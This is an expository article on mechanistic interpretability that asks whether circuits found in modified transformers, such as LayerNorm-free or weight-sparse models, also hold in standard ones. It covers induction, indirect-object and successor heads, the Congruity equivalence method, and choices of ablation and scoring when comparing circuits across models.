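# Testing whether circuits found in modified transformers also hold in standard ones

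## Circuits, modified models and the inference between them

Mechanistic interpretability research examines a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which computation produces its output. It usually studies transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, and usually explains them in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of components within a model, with the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. Circuits in ordinary transformers are hard to isolate, so many researchers study models with an altered design, for instance without an operation called layer normalization or with most weights at zero. Their findings apply to other models only if those models use the same mechanisms.

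### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Inside the model, each token starts as a vector from an embedding table. That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer *l* and position *i* as

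$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the output of the attention layer and *f* the output of the MLP layer. Layers only add. A vector written early stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, and because that vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to a given logit.

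Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to that point. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this operation can be separated into the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices, which multiply into a single "OV" matrix that determines what the head copies from there.

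MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They multiply the position's vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear activation function, and multiply the result by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The remaining part is layer normalization (LayerNorm). In GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, it comes before every attention layer, every MLP layer and the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of its input vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift, so that each layer receives vectors of a standard size.

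### Circuits, with three examples

The word "circuit" comes from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activity that tracks some property of the input. Researchers on language models mostly use a coarser version in which the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. They test a proposed circuit by ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an average value, and measure what the model has lost.

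The simplest well-understood case in a language model is induction, the continuation of a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", in which the surname consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The right next token is "urs", and two heads in different layers suffice to predict it:

1. At the position of "urs", a previous-token head attends one place back, to "D". It adds a vector to the stream at "urs" that amounts to a note: the token before this one was "D".
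2. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the stream, which now includes the notes from step 1, so the key at "urs" matches the query.
3. The induction head attends to "urs", and its OV matrix copies that token to the output by raising the logit of "urs".

Induction heads work because their keys sit one token later than the content they match. A one-layer model cannot do this, since it has no earlier head to copy information about each token to the next position. Elhage and colleagues checked their account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They later corrected an error in their measure of how strongly heads connect. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last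 several tokens, so the three steps are a minimal account of what happens even in a two-layer toy model.

This structure is much harder to identify from the weights of large models with MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour alone. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying).

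A longer circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They worked backward from the logits, replacing one head's activity along chosen routes with its activity on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They then measured the fall in logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They found 26 heads of seven kinds. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, the latter relying on previous-token heads, detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name-mover heads away from "John". Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and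 copy it to the output. Two other heads work against the correct answer, and eight backup name-movers do the copying if the regular ones are missing. With every head outside the circuit held at its average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. This account of the circuit is incomplete, so anyone looking for the IOI circuit in a second model has only a partial description to compare against. Knocking out all the regular name-movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, and a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by up to 3.09.

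Successor heads map an item of an ordered series to the next item, such as Monday to Tuesday. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) defined them by a test on the model's weights that uses no running text. They took the tokens of eight series (numbers, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months and letters), passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer and then through the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head passes for more than half of all the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, they also found that the head operates partly on features in the first MLP layer's output that encode a number's last digit, so that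 "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. Because the test uses the first MLP layer, a model without MLP layers cannot contain a successor head by this definition.

### Why researchers alter their models

LayerNorm complicates adding up contributions to a logit because it rescales the sum before the logit is computed. Suppose one head contributes 2 units toward the correct token and another contributes 1. If a third component writes a large, unrelated vector into the residual stream, the standard deviation may double, and both contributions halve although neither head has changed. Wang and colleagues had this problem with GPT-2's final LayerNorm, which left their measure of what each name-mover writes without the proper scale. They tried approximations, found them complicated, and got similar results either way. Elhage and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their mathematics because, they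 argued, it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That scaling is what halves the two heads' contributions in the example.

The number of connections is another difficulty. Every head reads a stream that all earlier components have added to, so any earlier head may influence any later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. GPT-2 small therefore has 9,504 pairs of heads and 28,512 possible links between them, not counting links that involve neurons. Neurons are even harder to analyze because some respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called these neurons "polysemantic" and described one in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. One remedy they hoped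 for was to train networks that do not develop such neurons.

The main alterations each go after one of these obstacles:

- Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers, which leaves an attention-only model whose heads they could analyse almost completely.
- Others take LayerNorm out of a trained GPT-2 and train it further until it works without.
- Some change the activation function or the form of the MLP layer, so that neurons respond to fewer unrelated things or the weights become directly readable.
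- Weight-sparse training holds most weights at zero, so that each component connects to few others.
- Sparse-attention methods restrict which positions or heads can pass information to one another.

### The universality hypothesis

Whether any of this tells us about other models depends on the third of three "speculative claims" that Olah and colleagues made in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that two kinds of low-level detector, for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in several image models, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They said proper evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those same features form in many models, and then showing the same weight structure between them in each. They argued that correlated activity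 is too weak a sign, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies will often be active together while computing different things.

If the universality hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers can build something like a periodic table of features and recognise its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they must pick a few particularly important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year". It could also be partly true, with some lessons transferring and others not. Olah and colleagues thought a negative answer would not be "completely fatal" to the field. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) go too far when they write, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that without universality the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. The IOI circuit is knowledge about GPT-2 small whether or not any other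 model contains it. But without universality, work on small and simple models would no longer save work on large ones.

### The inference from modified to standard models

Work on modified models relies on an inference. Researchers find that mechanism M produces some behaviour in a modified model and, because standard transformers show the same behaviour, infer that standard transformers also use M. A finding's representativeness is the degree to which it is also true of standard transformers.

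The inference is invalid as it stands, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes from the philosophy of science the view that a mechanism consists of component parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organization through which they give rise to the phenomenon. A matching output establishes none of these. Finding a matching component is not enough either, because it can do a different job in another circuit. GPT-2 small has induction heads that pass the standard test on random tokens, but in the IOI circuit their output serves mainly to signal the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads pass that signal on.

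A circuit found in a modified model may not hold in a standard one because the model was deliberately changed in the respect that makes mechanisms hard to read, whereas two ordinary training runs may differ only in their random starting weights. Standard transformers may spread a computation over many overlapping neurons because they have more features than neurons. If so, a model that cannot do this may have to compute the result in another way, and its tidy circuit would then be a product of the modification. Changes to architecture can affect which mechanisms form. Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer architecture in a way that changed whether and when induction heads form, and the model's gain from long context changed with them.

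Induction heads are an early case in which a finding from modified models carried over to standard ones. Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in attention-only models and reported that large models also form many induction heads, again built on previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed a stronger claim, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models. A modified model may therefore be representative of which mechanisms standard models contain without being representative of how much those mechanisms contribute.

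### What counts as standard in 2026

The standard transformers to which the findings are meant to apply have also changed. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embedding, gives every head its own keys and values, uses the GELU activation function, and has full softmax attention in every layer. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds that the models of 2024 and 2025 are structurally similar to GPT-2, with three common substitutions.

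Rotary position encoding has replaced absolute positions. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so positional information enters the attention scores without entering the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note a second induction algorithm that is available to models with positions in the residual stream, but rotary models can't use it. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, so heads are less separate than in GPT-2. Gated MLP layers, usually SwiGLU, multiply two projections of the input together, whereas GPT-2 applies GELU to one.

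Normalization has also changed. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists it both before and after each block in Google's Gemma 3, and only after the blocks in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The obstacle described above remains, because RMSNorm still divides every contribution by a quantity that depends on all the others.

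In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, so most parameters are unused for any given token. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active per token. Trinity Large, which Arcee AI began releasing in January 2026, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). If the first layer has experts, the test for successor heads needs restating, because it uses the first MLP, which may be a different network for "Monday" than for "January".

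Hybrid models keep full softmax attention in only some layers. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mainstream design choice and gives two patterns. Olmo 3 has three layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens for each layer of full attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, for each full one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage with the same three-to-one ratio of linear to softmax layers and no position encoding. Linear attention compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. Individual past tokens can then no longer be retrieved directly, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains. Step 2 of the induction mechanism matches a query against separately stored keys, which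 a linear layer does not have. Such a layer might still continue repeated sequences, but a test of which earlier token a head attends to no longer has a clear meaning there.

Tan and colleagues compared 59 model releases from 14 lineages and found that attention designs are diversifying, although the strongest open-weight models still retrieve individual tokens directly. If a standard transformer is one trained for general use with dense weights, softmax attention and normalization layers, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 clearly qualify. Solar Open 2 is a less clear case because it has softmax attention in only one layer out of four. The IOI circuit and the successor heads described above all come from the older group. If a finding from a LayerNorm-free model also holds in GPT-2, it applies to a design from 2019, but extending it to Qwen3.5 is a second inference that needs its own evidence.

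## Deciding what has to match

Before testing whether a circuit from one model also holds in another, a researcher has to specify what the two models must have in common. "They use the same mechanism" can mean at least six things:

- Same head positions: the heads that do the work have the same layer and number in both models, such as head 6 of layer 9, or 9.6 for short.
- Same attention pattern: corresponding heads read from the same tokens.
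- Same causal role: corresponding heads push the output in the same direction, so ablating them does the same kind of damage.
- Same steps in the same order: the same intermediate results pass from one kind of head to the next.
- Same abstract algorithm: one description of the procedure, with no mention of heads or layers, fits both models. For IOI, Wang and colleagues give this one: find the names, discard any that occur twice, output the one that is left.
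- Same share of the work: the mechanism accounts for a similar part of the behaviour in both models.

Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the next, as the IOI circuit illustrates.

### One task in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers where GPT-2 small has 12. They found every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described, and the main kinds acted in the same order, so the two models share the abstract algorithm and the main steps.

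The main name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in the small model, while those in the medium model include 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5. This difference in position matters little, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and renumbering them would change nothing. There is no reason to expect the same numbering in two separately trained models. Head positions are informative only when researchers make one model by further training the other.

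GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium also differ in their negative heads, which lower the logit of whatever token they attend to. The two in GPT-2 small attend mostly to "Mary", much as the name-movers do. Wang and colleagues speculate that lowering the correct answer's logit hedges the prediction, which reduces the loss when the model is wrong. GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, 19.1, which attends to the second "John" and so lowers the wrong answer's logit. Merullo and colleagues found that it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head in the model. The heads perform the same operation in both models, but with opposite effects, because they attend to different names.

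GPT-2 medium thus discards "John" in two ways. It steers the name-movers away from him, and it also subtracts his name from the output. The heads that direct 19.1's attention are mostly not the ones that direct the name-movers, so this is a partly separate route. "Discard the repeated name" describes both models correctly. "Negative heads work against the right answer" is true of GPT-2 small and false of GPT-2 medium. (It is also false of the Pythia models, according to Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.)

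Shared heads can also take part in different steps. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium a second task, in which the text lists three objects with their colours and then asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as for IOI. But in IOI the S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers' attention away from certain positions, while in the colour task a different group of heads passes the name-movers information about which object the question is about. The S-inhibition heads were still active in the colour task and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues made three S-inhibition heads and the negative head behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. A list of shared heads is therefore weak evidence for shared steps even inside one model, where a head's position identifies it.

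### Why equal outputs do not settle the matter

Many algorithms sort a list, and their outputs are identical. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of the same problem in neural networks. The original network has one layer and computes the absolute value of each input number with two neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Olah trained a transcoder on this network. A transcoder is a replacement layer that learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own units active. On random inputs, the transcoder recovered the original neurons almost exactly.

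Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. This repeated input, *p*, has ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional unit that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where λ and *b* are constants. The unit becomes active on *p* and writes *p*. It saves the transcoder from using three units where one will do, so the pressure toward few active units rewards it. Nothing in the original network singles out *p*.

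The two mechanisms respond differently when *p* changes slightly. If its first entry rises a little, the original network changes only its first output, whereas the memorising unit changes the first three together. Olah used this difference to repair the transcoder, adding a penalty that made its Jacobian (the table of how much each output changes with each input) match the original's. The memorising unit disappeared, although some of the other units remained slightly off. Olah presents all this as preliminary and with low confidence, but a counterexample needs only one working case, which this provides.

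The problem is probably worse for modified models than for transcoders. A transcoder has to reproduce the output of one particular layer, which Olah notes limits how much its mechanism can differ from that layer's. A modified model trained from scratch only has to predict text, so its layers don't have to match those of a standard transformer at any point.

Even a single network may have more than one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check the candidate explanations by brute force. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that got every answer right. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND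 or OR, that fitted its activity, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit.

They also worked from the algorithm to the network, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looking for neurons that act as the intermediate gates. They tested each match by intervention, giving a gate the value it would have on another input, doing the same to the corresponding neurons, and checking that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined 159 different assignments of gates to neurons. The same circuit can therefore support many algorithms, each of which can fit many parts of the network.

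As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, whose weights have to serve many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

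It is unclear how much of this carries over to transformers. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so a candidate circuit has few cases to get right, and nobody can enumerate GPT-2's circuits to see whether thousands would pass there too. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger models should show why. They also leave open whether the problem matters, since an explanation that predicts behaviour and allows control may be good enough even if it isn't the only one.

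If two researchers can find different circuits in the same model, a mismatch between the circuits found in two models may come from the search rather than the models. Researchers comparing models should at least run the same search on both and measure how much its results vary on a single model.

### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to this result by comparing whole families of circuits. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit: a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others, whose output stays within some tolerance of the circuit's output. An implementation of interpretation *A* is any setting of a network's internal functions (in practice, its weights) that *A* describes correctly, given a permitted way of matching the network's variables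 to those of *A*. Write *I(A)* for the set of all implementations of *A*. Two interpretations are then equivalent to within ε if

$$d_H\big(I(A_1),\, I(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

where $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance. To compute it, take each implementation in either set, find the nearest one in the other set, and keep the largest of these distances. If it is small, every network that fits the first interpretation has a close neighbour that fits the second, and vice versa.

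The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. At the coarsest level, every model is a single step from input to output. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may pick any level, two models with equal outputs always count as equivalent. Claiming that two models "do the same thing inside" is therefore meaningful only if researchers specify the level.

### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their algorithm, Congruity, takes two models and a number of rounds *n*:

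1. Set a running total *s* to zero, then carry out steps 2 to 5 *n* times.
2. Make two variants of the first model, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, by altering components that do not matter for the task. The variants should keep the model's interpretation, whatever it is.
3. Make two variants of the second model, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$, in the same way.
4. Compare the variants' hidden activity. If $h_1$ is at least as close to its sibling $h_1^*$ as to $h_2$, add 1 to *s*.
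5. Repeat the comparison from the other side. If $h_2$ is at least as close to $h_2^*$ as to $h_1$, add 1 to *s*.
6. After the last round, return $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

"Close" means that a linear map can turn one network's activity into the other's with little error:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \max\left( \inf_{\|A\| \le 1} \|A H_1 - H_2\|,\; \inf_{\|B\| \le 1} \|H_1 - B H_2\| \right)$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the concatenated hidden activations of all layers, and *A* and *B* are linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. Taking the larger of the two errors requires the translation to work both ways.

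If the two models' variants come from the same set, a sibling is closer than a stranger half the time. Each comparison then adds 1 in half the rounds, so *s/n* and the score are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, *s/n* is 2 and the score is 0.

However, the formula can fail to detect an obvious difference between the two sets of variants. Suppose the first model's variants sit in a tight cluster and the second model's are scattered widely around it. Step 4 then always adds 1 and step 5 never does, so *s/n* is 1 and the score is perfect. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the difference.

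Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the distance *d* to interpretive equivalence. The upper bound contains the diameters of both sets of implementations, so similar activity guarantees similar interpretations only if each interpretation fits a narrow range of networks. The lower bound is meant to establish the converse, that dissimilar activity implies different interpretations:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d(R_1, R_2) - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

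Each δ is the error in translating linearly between a model's layers and its output, Δ is an upper limit on the difference between the two models' outputs, and the denominator reflects how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activity. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows, under the same assumptions, that *d* is never larger than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the numerator is never positive and the bound rules nothing out. The argument that Congruity can detect a difference therefore depends on the experiments.

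### What Congruity found

The first experiment used a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list first and differ in how they check the result. For example, one tests whether all neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and another tests whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. Sun and Toneva turned each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, constraining each variant to keep the algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

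Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different algorithms in the sorting group, and 0.01 between the sorting group and the other two. So algorithms that share a first step get an intermediate score. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish algorithms when their outputs agree, but only in models designed to ensure that each follows its algorithm.

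The second experiment applied Congruity to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the activity of heads outside the IOI circuit with their activity on a sentence with the two names swapped. Over 200 sentences, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small scored higher than the other cross-family pairs. Sun and Toneva could not explain why, though they suggest that similarities between name-mover heads may be the reason.

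They think the result matches earlier circuit analyses, in which the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. The level at which the score detects this difference is unclear.

The circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe in Pythia has the same main stages as GPT-2's, so a score of 0.13 cannot mean that the families use different abstract algorithms. The role of the negative heads does not explain the score either. GPT-2 medium's negative head pushes down the wrong name, as Pythia's does, yet Congruity groups GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 small. Models within a family share their training data and most of their design, and the score may be picking up these similarities. Determining whether it reflects them or the algorithm would require models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

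The third experiment compared how GPT-2 labels words by part of speech after a few examples with how it predicts the next token in 100 sentences from the web. Congruity across all tokens was 0.48. It was no higher for articles and prepositions, but it was clearly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva had expected to depend mainly on syntax. A congruity score can be interpreted only against a baseline from the same kind of comparison. The 0.48 baseline here is higher than the average of 0.43 between two sorting algorithms for the same task, and far higher than the 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia on IOI.

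### Using it on modified models

Step 2 of congruity alters only components that do not matter, so the method seems to need a circuit before it can start. Sun and Toneva answer that the researcher only has to find some unimportant components, not explain the important ones, and that this is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. This is fair, but their IOI experiment did not test it because it relied on circuits that others had already worked out. The shortcut could fail with backup name-movers, which look unimportant one at a time while the regular name-movers are working, even though a variant that loses them has lost part of the mechanism.

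Congruity's reliance on linear maps is a bigger concern here. Removing LayerNorm or setting most weights to zero may change the geometry of a model's activations without changing its algorithm. If no linear map can undo the change, Congruity will give a low score to two models that work the same way. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear similarity may describe curved representations poorly, and they allow for more flexible maps. But a good fit from a more flexible map is weaker evidence that the two models work the same way.

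A high score between a modified and a standard model would therefore be useful evidence, provided that both counts are near one half and unrelated models score lower. A low score would be a reason to look closer. Neither score would show what the algorithm is or which heads carry it out, and many claims about circuits depend on those details. The table lists the weakest kind of sameness that each claim needs.

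| Claim about the standard model | Weakest sameness needed | Example from IOI |
|---|---|---|
| It can do the task | Equal outputs | It prefers "Mary" to "John" |
| It has heads that read from the same tokens | Attention pattern | A head at the end of the sentence attends to "Mary" |
| Ablating this kind of head will have the same effect | Causal role | Ablating a negative head helps GPT-2 small but harms GPT-2 medium |
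| It solves the task by the same general method | Abstract algorithm | It discards the repeated name and outputs the other |
| The circuit diagram applies to it | Steps in the same order, with the same causal roles | Duplicate detection feeds S-inhibition heads, which steer name-movers |
| The mechanism produces most of the behaviour | Causal role and share of the work | Name-movers supply most of the logit difference |
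| A particular numbered head does this job | Head position and causal role | Head 9.9 is still a name-mover after further training |

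## Finding the same mechanism in two different models

To test for a shared mechanism, researchers usually score every attention head for the behaviour they expect, ablate the highest-scoring heads, compare the damage with that from ablating randomly chosen heads, and check whether the candidate circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. These steps come from work on single models, and a choice that is harmless in one model can create or hide a difference when researchers compare two.

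### Prompts and models that allow a comparison

Both models have to be tested on the same prompts and split them into tokens in the same way. If a name is one token in one model and two in the other, the name-movers in the second perform a different task and the token positions no longer match. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models with about one billion active parameters and used only words that are single tokens in all three, which left 42 names for IOI.

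Both models must also be able to do the task, since a model that fails at it may have no mechanism to find. Xu could not use a 124-million-parameter model that had GPT-2's design but was trained on different data, because it preferred the correct name on only 57% of Xu's prompts. OpenAI's own GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, so each model has to be tested, even when its size and architecture are known.

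Researchers should report both accuracy and logit difference, because accuracy alone can miss a head's effect. Accuracy requires the correct name to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, while logit difference compares it only with the other name. OLMoE 1B-7B, one of Xu's three models, ranks the correct name first on only 58.6% of prompts but prefers it to the other name on 99.6%, because function words and punctuation often outrank both names. When Xu ablated five of its heads that attend to the repeated name, as S-inhibition heads do, accuracy hardly changed but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

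### Scoring every head

The score for induction heads uses repeated random tokens, such as "fig oak tin rum fig oak tin rum". At the second "fig", an induction head should attend to the first "oak", the token that came next last time. At the second "oak" its target is the first "tin", at the second "tin" the first "rum", and at the second "rum" the second "fig". Suppose a head gives these four targets attention weights of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. Its prefix-matching score is the average:

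$$\frac{0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5}{4} = 0.65$$

A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.16. An induction head must also pass the copying test of Olsson and colleagues.

Real tests use longer sequences, in which chance attention is much lower. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore divides by the even share:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the targets}}{1/(T-k)}$$

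where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, a head that gives the target 0.2 of its attention scores 0.2 × 255 = 51, just above Xu's threshold of 50. With 64 tokens it would need 0.79 to pass, so the two models must see sequences of the same length. By this formula no head can score above 255, yet Xu reports an induction head at 681. The published scores probably divide by each head's measured attention to the other tokens, which makes the ratio grow very quickly as attention concentrates.

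Scoring every head for each pattern is safer than labeling each head by its strongest one. Many heads in larger models attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, but may also have other functions. Head 11.14 in Pythia-410M scores 287 for attending to the first token and 124 for induction, and ablating it alone halves the model's accuracy on induction. The threshold for counting a head as an induction head also matters. Ablating three induction heads in this model reduced accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, and reducing it to zero required ablating all 11 heads that scored above 50. If a researcher finds only three of the heads in one model but all of them in another, the mechanisms will seem to differ in strength.

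Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate a copy score for name-movers. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of names for which the name itself is among the top five logits. All three name-movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

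Gould and colleagues test for successor heads using the weights, and a head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes. Xu instead looked for successor heads by selecting those that attend to the current item. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. Attention scores and weight scores for the same kind of head can therefore pick out different heads, so researchers need to use one definition for both models.

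### What to put in a head's place

A high score shows what a head can do. To test whether the model relies on that head for a task, the researcher has to intervene by replacing the head's output, and must choose what to replace it with.

| Replacement | Removes | Keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head writes | Nothing | Later layers receive input unlike any they had in training |
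| Mean over similar prompts | What varies among them, such as which name is repeated | What they share, such as the fact that a name comes next | The average may match no real prompt |
| Resampling (the head's output on another prompt) | What differs between the two prompts | What the two prompts share | It brings in the other prompt's information |

Activation patching is resampling with an altered but carefully matched prompt. Researchers can insert activity from the altered prompt into the normal run to see what breaks, or insert normal activity into the altered run to see what recovers. As *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out, patching misses any component whose activity is the same in both prompts, even if the task depends on it.

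Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on a head's average output. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In IOI, mean ablation tests only the components that determine which name the model outputs, while zero ablation also tests the components that make it output a name at all.

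The demonstration used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads uses only the positional information in its input, which is the same for every text. Resampling the connection that carries this information leaves the information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had appeared to miss part of the circuit, but all three were perfect when judged against the circuit that resampling requires.

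Some findings hold across different ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, where the examples in the prompt teach a model to add one to every sum. Zero, mean and prompt-specific ablation of the responsible heads all reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%.

But the choice of intervention can also create a difference between models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identifies circuits by swapping in activity from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, its circuit for completing Python docstrings in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, while the counterpart in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. Researchers can catch such cases by testing one fixed set of heads with several interventions, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does.

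### Comparing the damage with chance

Ablating almost any group of heads does some harm, and models differ in how much ablation they tolerate. The matched-random control measures this by ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers. Xu used it on a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text. Ablating four first-layer heads reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while ablating four others from that layer left it at 0.85. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer reduced it to 0.13, so the first four accounted for nearly all of the layer's contribution.

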